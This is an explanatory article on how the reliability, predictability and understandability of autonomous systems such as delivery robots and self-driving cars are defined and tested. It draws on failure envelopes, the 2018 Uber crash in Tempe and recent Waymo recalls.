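# Reliability, Predictability and Understandability of Autonomous Systems: How They Are Defined, Specified and Verified

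## What are the "ilities", and how do autonomous systems strain them?

Systems engineers call reliability, predictability and understandability "ilities", after the ending that most of their names share. An ility describes how well a whole system serves people over time, rather than which functions it performs. Maintainability, safety and flexibility are also ilities. For most of the history of engineering, a trained person operated the system and made up for many of its shortcomings. Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, inspection drones and some software agents, perceive their surroundings and select their own actions without a person directing each one. The judgement that an operator used to supply becomes part of the machine, and someone has to show in advance that that judgement is good enough.

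*Investigating Relationships and Semantic Sets amongst System Lifecycle Properties (Ilities)* (de Weck, Ross and Rhodes, 2012) defines ilities as desired properties that often appear only after a system has entered use. They concern effects over more time and on more people than the primary functional requirements do. The definition excludes properties that every system has, such as size and weight. Engineers often distinguish the two kinds of requirement by the verb. A functional requirement states what a system shall do, such as "the lift shall carry passengers between floors", while an ility requirement states what it shall be, such as "the lift shall be safe and easy to repair". A buyer can check the function on the day of delivery, but a lift that passes that check may still break down every month.

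Engineers have long been interested in these properties. In a database of engineering literature that goes back to 1884, de Weck and colleagues found about 1.3 million articles, published up to 2010, that named one of about twenty ilities. They treat safety, quality and reliability as the classical ones. Quality and safety drew attention early, in railways, bridges and mines, and later in electromechanical products for a wider public. The list grew much longer in the second half of the twentieth century, as larger systems produced side effects that people could no longer ignore. They say this took so long because nobody wanted to pay for properties that did not contribute directly to a system's main function, and in some cases that changed only after decades of use.

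Ilities belong to the whole system because they depend on how its parts work together. A vehicle's camera, computer and brakes can each meet their own specification, and the vehicle can still hit something because the camera's delay leaves the brakes too little distance to stop. *Systems Engineering and Quality Attributes*, by Pyster, Olwell and colleagues, describes such properties as largely a function of the whole. *On Using Ilities of Non-Functional Properties for Subsystems and Components* (2017) argues for applying ilities to parts as well. The two positions are compatible. A camera has its own reliability, but knowing it isn't enough to work out the vehicle's reliability. Changing one ility can also affect others. A more secure system may be harder to use, and a more reliable one may cost more to buy and less to maintain.

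Engineers who work with ilities admit that the vocabulary is unsettled. Pyster and colleagues list "quality attributes", "non-functional requirements" and "specialties" as other names for the same family. The terms for individual ilities are also unsettled. In one exercise, de Weck and colleagues gave twelve people with experience of the field a list of ilities with definitions, split them into four groups, and asked each group to draw which ilities serve as means to which others. The groups drew 80 distinct links, of which 13 were drawn by three or more groups and 44 by only one. Some terms overlapped in meaning (nobody could cleanly separate robustness from survivability), and "flexibility" meant slightly different things to different groups. The exercise was small and preliminary, but the participants disagreed despite using these terms professionally and having the same definitions.

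One solution is to describe the wanted behaviour in terms an engineer can test, without having to agree on a label such as flexibility. In *Ilities Semantic Basis*, Ross and Rhodes (2019) built a prototype tool in which the user first chooses among competing dictionaries of ilities, then specifies what should change, in response to what, how fast and at what cost. Their example is a fleet of 20 satellites that its owner can enlarge when demand rises, within six months and for at most $2 million per satellite.

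### Where the three properties fall in the standard lists

For software, the closest thing to an agreed list is the international standard ISO/IEC 25010:2023, a reference model for specifying, measuring and evaluating product quality (ISO, 2023). It has nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. The 2023 edition changed the list by adding safety and replacing "usability" with "interaction capability" and "portability" with "flexibility".

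Some researchers think the nine are too few for autonomy. After a workshop of 30 participants in June 2024, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, proposed seven further qualities:

- privacy
- robustness, which means continuing to function, perhaps at a lower level, after a fault or a wrong input
- trustworthiness
- sustainability
- ethics, responsibility and accountability
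- respect for social and cultural norms
- transparency, which includes making clear to people when they are dealing with an AI system

They concede that many of the concerns in their report also apply to conventional systems, but argue that these matter more when a system makes decisions with little or no human oversight. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (Cummings, 2023) adds two more concerns. Auditability is the need to document and assess the data and models behind a system. Passive vulnerability is the risk that small changes in the surroundings will mislead a learned model, as when a little tape on a speed limit sign led a Tesla to accelerate towards 85 miles per hour instead of 35.

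Of the three properties, only reliability consistently appears on these lists. Understandability is not a separate entry in either the nine or the seven. The closest property is transparency, and Farrell and colleagues note that explainability, transparency, interpretability and understandability still have no universally accepted definitions. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) does include "the ability to be understood" among the properties of a trustworthy system, alongside safety and reliability. Predictability appears on none of these lists, even though Farrell and colleagues write that autonomy makes a system's behaviour harder to predict, and call for predictable behaviour from a robot that inspects nuclear plants. People who build autonomous systems want predictability but have not given it a standard definition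 or measure.

### Automation and autonomy

An automatic system, such as a thermostat, carries out a fixed response to a defined trigger, whereas an autonomous system is given a task and determines its own actions. The Department of Defense defines autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine that can operate without external control, and its guidance excludes automatic systems without complex rules. NASA draws the same distinction but adds that autonomy often uses automation as a building block. Artificial intelligence is one means of carrying out a delegated task, but a system without machine learning can still be autonomous.

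The border between automatic and autonomous systems is blurred in places. Anti-lock brakes compare a sensor reading with a threshold and pump the brakes accordingly. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, counts this as a simple autonomous capability. The Department of Defense would probably call it automatic. For testing, the number of things the action depends on matters more than the label, and anti-lock brakes depend on very few.

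By contrast, a hypothetical knee-high delivery robot on wheels carries parcels along pavements and across roads with nobody steering it. It has cameras, a distance sensor, a map and a list of addresses. It operates on dry days, wet days, dry nights and wet nights. Rain lengthens the stopping distance of approaching cars and leaves drops on the camera lenses, while in darkness only a car's headlights are visible. These four conditions make up the robot's operational design domain, the stated conditions for which its makers designed it and in which they permit it to operate. Snow is outside this domain. A crossing fails if the robot collides with a vehicle or moves so close in front of one that the driver has to brake hard or swerve.

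### From perception to action

Sparrow and colleagues divide such a machine's decision-making into perceiving, reasoning and selecting. (Military writers often use a related scheme, the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.) At the kerb, the robot's perception software turns raw sensor values into labelled objects with positions, such as a car 60 metres to the left. People do this without effort, but engineers have to design every stage of it for a machine. The results go into a world model, the database that the later steps use. Reasoning uses the world model to predict, for instance, when the car will reach the crossing point. Selection compares the available courses of action, such as going now, waiting or trying another crossing, and picks one based on the robot's task. Sparrow and colleagues prefer "select" to "decide" for this last step because the machine has already made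 decisions during perception, such as whether a signal indicates an object.

If the robot rolls out in front of the car, its perception software may have mistaken the headlights for street lamps. Or it may have located the car correctly, but the reasoning step underestimated the car's speed. Both steps may also have worked, but the selection rule gave too much weight to punctuality. Or every step may have worked as designed, but the world model had no entry for a wet road, so the robot left the driver a gap that would have been ample in dry weather. Sparrow and colleagues call such a world model incomplete rather than incorrect. Their example is a vehicle that brakes badly on ice because it stores no information about temperature or recent weather.

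Each fault needs a different repair, but they all look the same to an outside observer. This problem arises in the paper's discussion of the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The paper was written before investigators had finished, so it could only list possible explanations. The software might have mistaken the pedestrian for a plastic bag, misjudged where they were relative to the road, or predicted that they would be clear in time. It might also have identified the hazard correctly but left the response to the safety driver because false alarms were so common. The paper concludes that testers cannot establish whether decision-making is dependable just by watching the whole system on its missions, and that they need instruments to record its internal steps. This is harder with some designs because, as the paper acknowledges, some AI approaches do not clearly separate the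 three steps.

### The state space

A system's state space is the set of all combinations of inputs, internal states and surroundings that could occur. For anti-lock brakes, it is small enough for ordinary testing. The delivery robot's four conditions are a drastic simplification of its state space, because each further factor multiplies the number of combinations. Including whether a parked van blocks the view turns four conditions into eight, and the angle of the sun, the number of pedestrians and the battery's charge multiply them again. The Department of Defense puts the possible conditions and scenarios for a military system in the billions to trillions, since weather, terrain, traffic and other parties all vary. Sparrow and colleagues add the contents of the machine's memory and the many paths that execution can take through software whose outputs feed back into its inputs, and call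 the result the state-space explosion.

Testers can learn about a system's behaviour from a small sample of cases, as pollsters do with voters, but only if they know the system's operational profile, meaning how often each operating condition occurs in actual use. Sparrow and colleagues argue that for autonomous systems this distribution is likely to be unknown, even when no adversary is trying to shift it. The software's response is also highly nonlinear, so passing a test is weaker evidence about similar cases than engineers are used to. A steel beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a robot that crosses a road safely in light rain and in heavy rain may still fail in between, when a low sun catches the wet surface. If the system keeps learning after its release, even the set of states it could reach becomes hard to foresee.

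The paper's strongest claim is that nobody can ever test even a representative sample of the combinations. This now looks too pessimistic about the number of tests possible, because the Department of Defense describes simulations that run faster than real time and can examine a system's software over trillions of scenarios. The unknown operational profile is the harder obstacle, and simulation does not remove it. A simulated wet night may also not resemble a real one. Farrell and colleagues report that, for a robot arm meant to capture space debris, requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran up against the limits of the physical hardware.

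These properties matter more when there is no human operator. Designers of conventional systems could rely on operators' training and common sense in many unusual situations, but an autonomous system needs explicit evidence that it can handle each one. Human operators also differ, whereas machines with the same design and training are likely to share failure modes, as Sparrow and colleagues point out. If one delivery robot misinterprets headlights on a wet road, the whole fleet may make the same mistake that evening.

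Engineers check a system through verification and validation. In verification, they check whether the system meets its specification. In validation, they check whether the specified system serves its purpose, in the most realistic setting they can arrange. A delivery robot that never enters a road while any vehicle is in sight might pass verification against a rule requiring this but fail validation, because it would never deliver anything on a busy street. The state-space explosion makes both harder, because testers cannot try every combination of conditions that the specification covers, and its authors cannot foresee every combination that the robot will meet on the street.

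Reliability is how often a system fails under stated conditions. For an autonomous system, it also includes knowing the failure envelope, which is the boundary between the conditions in which the system stays within its failure limit and those in which it does not. Predictability is how well a person can say in advance what the system will do in a particular situation. A robot that stops at every puddle is highly predictable but unreliable as a courier. Understandability is how well a person in a given role can grasp why the system acts as it does and what it can and cannot do. Someone may understand a system in this sense without being able to predict its next move. The three properties also depend on one another. Testers need some predictability to extend their results from the crossings they tried to the ones they did not, and people who understand why the robot stops at puddles can better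 predict what it will do at a patch of ice.

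## What does it mean to call an autonomous system reliable?

In the classical definition, reliability is the probability that a system works for a stated time under stated conditions. Engineers developed the mathematics for physical parts, such as the motor that drives a delivery robot's wheels. If such motors fail at a constant rate λ, the probability that one of them is still working after time t is

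R(t) = exp(−λt)

A motor with a constant failure rate λ of one failure per 10,000 hours of running has a 99% chance of getting through its first 100 hours. Its mean time between failures is 1/λ, or 10,000 hours. The motor has only a 37% chance of still working after that long, so the mean is not a lifetime that most such motors reach.

A constant failure rate means that a motor that has run for 5,000 hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Real parts behave this way, at best, in the middle of their lives. Manufacturing defects cause extra failures early on and wear causes more at the end, so a graph of failure rate against age is shaped like a bathtub seen from the side. Engineers allow for wear by letting λ rise with age. Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues warn in *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (2019) that designers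 can no longer assume even this bathtub curve, and need to monitor the hardware throughout its life.

It makes sense to measure a motor's reliability by its hours of operation because heat, friction and vibration gradually damage it. Wrong decisions depend more on the circumstances the system encounters. If a robot's software mistakes headlights for street lamps on a wet road, it can do so in its first hour of service, and it will probably do so again whenever the same circumstances return. On dry roads it may run for years without making the mistake. An engineer can still divide the number of mistakes by the hours of operation, but the result depends mostly on how often the road was wet.

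The classical definition of reliability includes "stated conditions", which makers of conventional equipment take seriously. As Gorman and Payne (2019) describe in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, such equipment usually has to perform reliably at the edges of its stated range to pass acceptance testing, and it comes with warnings about use beyond that range. The user then makes sure, before and during use, that conditions stay within the limits. An autonomous system may have no user nearby to do this, so its makers need to know much more about where the limits are.

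Engineers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Jenihhin and colleagues note that the rate of physical faults can be measured objectively, but deciding whether a fault's consequences amount to a failure, and how serious it is, is partly a matter of judgement. The delivery robot's failure rate would be much lower if its makers counted only collisions and left out the times drivers had to brake hard. Reliability also differs from safety. A robot that breaks down on the pavement every week is unreliable but fairly safe. If it failed only once a year, but did so by rolling under a bus, it would be more reliable and less safe.

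### The failure envelope

Write c for a combination of operating conditions, such as rain and darkness, and P(failure | c) for the probability of a failure in those conditions. If L is the highest failure probability that the people responsible will accept, the system is good enough in the set of conditions

{c : P(failure | c) ≤ L}

and the failure envelope is the boundary of that set. Suppose the hypothetical delivery robot fails at 1 crossing in 10,000 on dry days, 1 in 2,000 on wet days, 1 in 1,000 on dry nights and 1 in 50 on wet nights. With a limit of 1 in 500, only wet nights lie outside the envelope. A stricter city that set the limit at 1 in 1,500 would exclude dry nights too, although nothing about the robot had changed.

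The envelope need not match the operational design domain. Wet nights, for example, are in the robot's domain but outside its envelope. Ideally, the makers would define the domain to fit inside the envelope with a margin.

Rain and light also vary continuously, so the real boundary is more like a curve on a chart of rainfall against brightness. The figure for wet nights is an average over drizzle and downpours, and the robot might be acceptable in drizzle but fail far too often in downpours. Any failure probability for a set of conditions averages over everything the description of those conditions leaves out.

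Testers have to estimate P(failure | c) from trials, and the estimate has a margin of error. A condition is inside the envelope if the whole margin is below the limit, and outside it if the whole margin is above the limit. If the margin includes the limit, or if nobody has run any trials, the condition belongs to a third region, where testers don't know whether the failure probability is below the limit. For the delivery robot, snow is in this region. The robot might cope well with snow, but its makers have no evidence either way.

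The Department of Defense asks for a similar three-part map in its 2025 guidebook. It wants testing to show when a system performs effectively, when it is ineffective, unreliable, unsafe or vulnerable, and when its performance is uncertain. The second category is broader than exceeding a failure limit, since it includes weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. The guidebook later restates the third category as conditions in which the system is "unpredictable", but a system can be unpredictable even when its failure rate is known. A robot that slips at random on half of all icy crossings is unpredictable from one crossing to the next, but its failure rate on ice is known, and ice is outside its envelope. The department also notes that components whose inner workings testers cannot inspect have unknown performance in untested scenarios, which is a reason to expect a large unknown region.

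### How the mix of conditions changes the average

A single failure rate for the robot has to be an average over conditions, weighted by the operational profile. In an ordinary year, 70% of its crossings are on dry days, 15% on wet days, 10% on dry nights and 5% on wet nights. In winter the shares are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. The table gives the expected number of failures in 100,000 crossings under each profile.

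| Condition | Failure rate per crossing | Crossings, ordinary year | Failures, ordinary year | Crossings, winter | Failures, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 1 in 10,000 | 70,000 | 7 | 40,000 | 4 |
| Wet day | 1 in 2,000 | 15,000 | 7.5 | 20,000 | 10 |
| Dry night | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 20 |
| Wet night | 1 in 50 | 5,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 400 |
| Total | | 100,000 | 124.5 | 100,000 | 434 |

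The average failure rate is about 0.12% in an ordinary year and 0.43% in winter. The same robot, running the same software, fails more than three times as often in winter because the weather is worse and the nights are longer. In an ordinary year, wet nights account for 5% of crossings and 80% of failures.

The average failure rate is also a poor guide to any particular day. At 0.12% per crossing, a robot would have an 88% chance of making 100 crossings without a failure, but the actual chance is 99% on a dry day and 13% on a wet night.

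Developers of machine learning models often report accuracy on a test set, which is an average that depends on the mix of examples in the set. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) cautions that such figures can inspire too much confidence, because relying on them assumes that most future data will resemble the data already seen.

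### When a known envelope is worth more than a low average

An owner who knows about the wet nights can keep the robot indoors on them. In an ordinary year, that leaves 24.5 failures in 95,000 crossings, or about 0.026%, which is nearly five times lower than before. In winter, the rate falls tenfold to about 0.043%, but the robot makes a fifth fewer crossings.

Suppose a rival robot fails at only 0.05% of crossings in an ordinary year, compared with 0.12% for the first robot, but nobody knows in which conditions it fails. If the first robot's owner stops sending it out on wet nights, it will fail about half as often as the rival. The rival's owner doesn't know which conditions to avoid and can't forecast its failure rate for the winter, which will be about 0.03% if all its failures happen on dry days and 0.2% if they all happen on wet nights. It is also hard for the owner to decide what to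 repair or when to send a person along.

This advantage disappears if the owner cannot keep the robot inside its envelope. Someone has to recognise a wet night in time, and rain may start when the robot is already half a mile from home. If the owner fails to recognise one wet night in ten, the winter failure rate rises from 0.043% to 0.09%. A ship in mid-ocean has to operate in whatever weather it meets. The envelope may also exclude the work the buyer needs done, as it would for a restaurant that delivers mostly on winter evenings.

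A low enough average failure rate can also make the rival the better choice. If the rival failed at 1 crossing in 10 million, its failure rate on wet nights would be 1 in 500,000 even if all its failures happened then, which is far lower than the first robot's rate on dry afternoons. Few owners could know that a rate was so low, because establishing it takes a very large number of crossings. The comparison also assumes that light and rain are the conditions that matter. If the first robot had a weakness unrelated to either, such as trouble with street parades, a breakdown of its failures by light and rain would give its owner false confidence.

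### The Tempe crash

Uber's test vehicle showed a weakness of this kind in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's records. The modified Volvo was travelling at about 44 miles per hour at night. Its radar detected a woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, as she pushed a bicycle across the road well away from any marked crossing.

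For the next four seconds the software kept switching its label for her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". At each change it discarded her earlier positions and, with no history to go on, treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing.

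The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so they had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that it would brake hard only if that would avoid the collision entirely. By then hard braking was too late to do so, and the software instead sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car struck the woman at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

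Because of the relabelling, the software recognised the emergency too late for the car to stop within its own braking limits. At that speed, and with the gentle build-up of braking that Uber required, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop within those limits. It was about 50 metres from her when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, and about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency.

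The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a count of failed components would have been zero. The car was also inside its operational design domain, which restricted Uber's Tempe tests to 45 miles per hour, non-highway roads, and weather without heavy rain or snow, but did not exclude darkness. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its vehicles in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the Uber car, so the company's record gave little sign of trouble with pedestrians.

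Even so, Uber could have found this edge. Its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and the company trained them for it. But nobody had used that knowledge to make the software handle such crossings or to restrict where it could drive. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk and managed it with further layers of protection.

Uber was relying on the operator to cover such gaps. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for jaywalking. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.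 This is good evidence that Uber had fixed this fault, but rerunning a known crash cannot show how many similar faults remained.

### Failures in recent self-driving operations

*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (Cummings, 2026) sorts California's 2023 self-driving car crashes into four types, using reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In half of the crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of a self-driving car that had braked, possibly for an obstacle that did not exist. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other people. Failures to detect things such as poles, gates and flooded roads accounted for 10%, and faulty plans for 7%. According to Cummings, designers had anticipated only the last two types, 17% of the crashes, and the other two were discovered on public roads.

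These percentages are shares of crashes rather than failure rates, and the largest is uncertain. Rear-end collisions also make up around 30% of human drivers' crashes, so some of the self-driving cars may have braked for good reason. But even if the share of false detections is well below half, most of the crashes were still of types designers had not foreseen.

The recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, give a more detailed view of single edges:

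- Its cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then moved off before the lights had gone out, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records.
- On faster roads they could slow down for standing water and then drive into it, according to NHTSA (2026). One empty car did this in San Antonio in April 2026.
- One followed a police officer's directions at a junction until something briefly hid the officer from view, and then had a collision, as reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.
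- Another tried to pass a police car that was weaving across a California freeway to hold back traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, notes that human newcomers to the state find this manoeuvre confusing too, but tend to slow down.

In the first three cases, the car initially responded properly but did not sustain the response. It would have passed a test that ended once it had slowed or stopped.

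The same company claims 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer serious ones, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Cummings objects that remote staff help all such cars, so the figures do not show that the software drives better than people. That is a fair point about the software, but passengers and pedestrians encounter the car and its remote staff together, and the figures measure how safe the two are together. The cars could still have a serious weakness around school buses without much effect on these averages, because a car meets a stopped school bus on very few of its miles.

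Waymo has responded much as the delivery robot's owner did to wet nights. *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (Fox Business, 2026) reports that the company tightened its weather restrictions on the day of the San Antonio incident. This approach has been less successful on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes what happened at roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April 2026 after its cars drove past closure signs in Phoenix, and again in May after others drove between cones near San Francisco. It updated the software in June and returned to the freeways. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after they had again entered closed construction zones, and the company suspended freeway driving across the country. Either the repair was incomplete or the engineers had set the limits of the envelope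 incorrectly, and either way the company believed its cars were inside the envelope when they were not.

### When a whole fleet fails together

The roadworks failures came in clusters. Cars drove into closed zones in Phoenix five times on 19 April, and seven entered active construction lanes near San Francisco on 18 May. Motors wear at different rates, so seven would hardly ever burn out in one area on the same day. The cars, however, ran the same software and met the same problem at the roadworks. According to NHTSA's recall report, an estimated 100% of the 3,871 affected systems had the defect. As is normal for software, every copy had the flaw, whether or not the car drove into roadworks.

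Duplicating parts, a standard way to make systems reliable, does not protect against flaws that the duplicates share. If one motor has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a trip, two motors that fail independently have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both failing. A second computer that runs the same software on the same camera images does not protect against a misread headlight, because both computers will misread it.

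They also change how failures are spread over time. Suppose a company runs 100 delivery robots that make 20 crossings each per day. Its failures would average about 2.5 a day over an ordinary year, but it would see only one in about five dry days, and 40 in a single wet night if the whole fleet went out. Emergency services could cope with a few failures a day much more easily than with 40 in one night. Even a cautious response can cause trouble when every vehicle makes it at once. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars halted in traffic and caused gridlock, as IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) recounts.

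One benefit is that engineers can learn about every car from one car's mistake and fix the whole fleet with a single repair. Waymo installed its June software update on every affected car within two weeks, faster than any carmaker could replace a faulty axle across a fleet. But a repair that doesn't work also reaches every car. Waymo said in late 2025 that it had fixed the school-bus problem. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported another violation in Austin after the fix, as were most of the violations behind the investigation that NHTSA opened in November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of cars recalled that month at 4,488, the entire driverless fleet.

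### Adding resilience

Gorman and Payne argue that a fixed probability of failure does not fully describe a system that can detect problems and respond to them. Engineers often calculate this probability with a fault tree, a diagram that uses "and" and "or" to show which combinations of basic faults cause an overall failure. For example, a robot might lose its drive if its battery fails or if both its motors fail. If the battery has a 0.1% chance of failing and each motor has a 1% chance, the robot has about a 0.11% chance of losing its drive. An ordinary fault tree cannot easily represent a system that contains a fault and then recovers from it.

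The method works for open-loop control, in which a machine follows a set procedure regardless of the results, like a lawn sprinkler on a timer. Autonomous systems use closed-loop control, in which they observe the effects of their actions and adjust. Gorman and Payne regard the reliability of such a system as its ability to stay close to an acceptable state, or return to it, when disturbed. They call this broader quality resilience and divide it into prevention, response and recovery. Their main example is a crewless ship, which may be far from anyone who could repair it.

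On a wet night, raindrops on the delivery robot's lens are a disturbance. A wiper prevents most of them from blocking its view. If the view still gets worse, the robot can respond by waiting at the kerb, and it recovers when it has cleaned the lens and set off again. This fits the definition of the envelope, because the probability of failure is the probability of a disturbance multiplied by the probability that the robot does not contain it. If the robot loses sight of traffic at 1 crossing in 10 on wet nights and contains 80% of these disturbances, it fails at 1 crossing in 50. If its engineers raise that 80% to 95%, it fails at 1 in 200 in the same rain, which is closer to a limit of 1 in 500 but still outside it.

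Gorman and Payne offer a concept without trial data, and they say it need not change the metrics of reliability. It is useful because it leads engineers to measure how a system copes with disturbances as well as how often they occur. This may be the only way to prepare for events that nobody foresaw, since a robot that stops whenever it cannot see can do so without identifying the cause.

A response can also do harm when it is used outside its own failure envelope. Pulling over is normally sensible after a collision, but not when a person is under the car. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. According to Cummings, the Cruise car braked hard but hit her, and she fell underneath, where it had no sensors to detect her. It then moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

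## What is predictability, and why do users need it?

The owner of a delivery robot can use its failure rate to estimate how many crossings will go wrong in a year. A driver approaching on a wet evening needs the robot to be predictable, because the failure rate doesn't show whether the robot at the kerb is about to move. This distinction between reliability and predictability comes from *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on human control of weapons. It defines reliability as a measure of how often a system fails, and predictability as a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. The failure envelope already supports some predictions, such as that about 1 in 50 crossings will fail on wet nights. Predictability also covers everything a system does when it isn't failing, such as how long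 it waits and which way it turns.

The ICRC distinguishes a narrow sense of predictability, knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, from a broad sense, knowing the outcome of using it. Its main example is the anti-personnel landmine. A well-made mine is very reliable, because it detonates whenever something heavy enough presses on it, and its mechanism is well understood. But the soldier who lays it doesn't know who will step on it, or when. Mines are therefore predictable only in the narrow sense, and the harm they did to civilians led to a treaty banning them in 1997. A loitering weapon that circles until it detects a certain kind of radar signal and then dives at the source is also predictable only in the narrow sense. Its user knows how it picks a target but not which radar it will hit or who will be nearby.

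For the delivery robot, narrow predictability might mean knowing that it sets off when its software estimates a gap in traffic of at least eight seconds. Broad predictability would mean knowing whether tonight's parcel will arrive by nine and whether any driver will have to brake. People can have some broad predictability without the narrow kind. A neighbour who has watched the robot for a month may know that it always lets the bus go by, without knowing how its software works.

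### Deterministic systems can still surprise people

A deterministic system always produces the same output from the same input and internal state. A repeatable one gives the same result when someone runs the same test again. Neither property guarantees predictability, which also depends on what a person knows and can work out in time. For example, most random-number generators in computers are deterministic and produce the same list of numbers when started from the same seed, but a user who doesn't know the seed can't predict the next number.

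The robot's software may likewise respond identically to identical camera images, but no two wet nights produce identical images. One raindrop in a different place on the lens might change the estimated gap from 8.1 seconds to 7.9, and the robot would wait instead of going. Its hesitation would seem random to its owner. A tester couldn't put the raindrops back where they were, so the trial would not be repeatable even though the software was deterministic. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study of how such weapons might fail, gives a more familiar example, in which someone sets an alarm clock to p.m. instead of a.m. and oversleeps because the clock does exactly what it was set to do.

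Conversely, a system can be partly random and still be predictable in the ways that matter. If each robot waited a random one to three seconds before setting off, so that robots at the same kerb didn't all start together, their owner could still predict that they would cross only when the road was clear.

Machine learning weakens narrow predictability too, because developers do not write the rules and may not know what a system has learned. If the system keeps learning in service, the way it works changes while users are still getting used to it. Predictability also depends on the system's surroundings. According to the ICRC, an aircraft's autopilot is much easier to make predictable than a self-driving car, partly because airspace is relatively simple.

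### What users do with predictions

Users need predictions to decide whether to give a system a task, when to watch it and when to step in. Scharre divides effective control into the operator's ability to predict a system's behaviour, including the conditions in which it will fail, and the ability to correct it when it does. More of one can make up for less of the other, so an operator who can stop a machine instantly can tolerate some surprises. Once operators lose contact with a machine, they depend entirely on the prediction made before it set off.

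Being able to predict a system's behaviour helps a supervisor intervene in time. According to the ICRC, a supervisor needs knowledge of the current situation, enough time to act and a working means of taking control. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software registered the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which is very little time for someone not expecting trouble. A supervisor who knows that the system responds badly to people crossing mid-block can start braking when someone steps off the kerb.

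Predictions are more useful for deciding when to watch a robot if its failures are concentrated in conditions the supervisor can foresee. The delivery robot fails about 12 times in 10,000 crossings, and 10 of those failures happen on the 500 wet-night crossings. If a remote supervisor watches only those 500 and prevents every failure there, about 2 failures remain. A second robot fails just as often, but its failures are unrelated to the weather or anything else the supervisor can foresee, so the supervisor can't tell which crossings to watch.

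| In 10,000 crossings | Failures mostly on wet nights | Failures at random |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures | 12.45 | 12.45 |
| Crossings watched | 500 | 500 |
| Failures prevented | 10 | 0.6 |
| Share of failures prevented | 80% | 5% |
| Crossings watched per failure prevented | 50 | about 800 |

To prevent 80% of the second robot's failures, the supervisor would have to watch 8,000 crossings instead of 500.

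Real supervisors make mistakes, and they do worse when failures are rare. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) quotes a US Army general who described watching an air defence system as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to sustain this kind of vigilance. It should be easier to stay alert for an hour on a wet night, when one crossing in 50 goes wrong, than through weeks in which one in 800 does. Even on wet nights, though, 490 of the 500 crossings go well, so the supervisor knows when to pay attention but not which crossing will fail.

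### Mental models and calibrated trust

Few users have a table of failure rates, so most rely on a mental model, which is their own idea of what the system does and when it goes wrong. Researchers use the term loosely, and *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, describes the concept as fragmented. Engineers call it an automation surprise when a system does something that its operator, relying on their mental model, had no reason to expect, even though the system may be working exactly as its designers intended.

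Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its abilities warrant. Relying on it too much is called misuse, and relying on it too little is called disuse. (This is different from the calibration of a system's own confidence scores.) No single level of trust is right for a robot that works well on dry days and badly on wet nights. An owner who considers it "99.9% reliable" is about right on average but will still send it out in the rain. Hawley argues that trust must develop from experience and will always be specific to a situation.

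People find it hard to predict how well an AI system will do on a new task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who moved to a new task carried over their expectations from the previous one, though a rational user would have started afresh. They seemed to judge the assistant as a whole rather than each ability separately. Someone who has seen a chatbot write fluently may therefore trust its factual claims too much.

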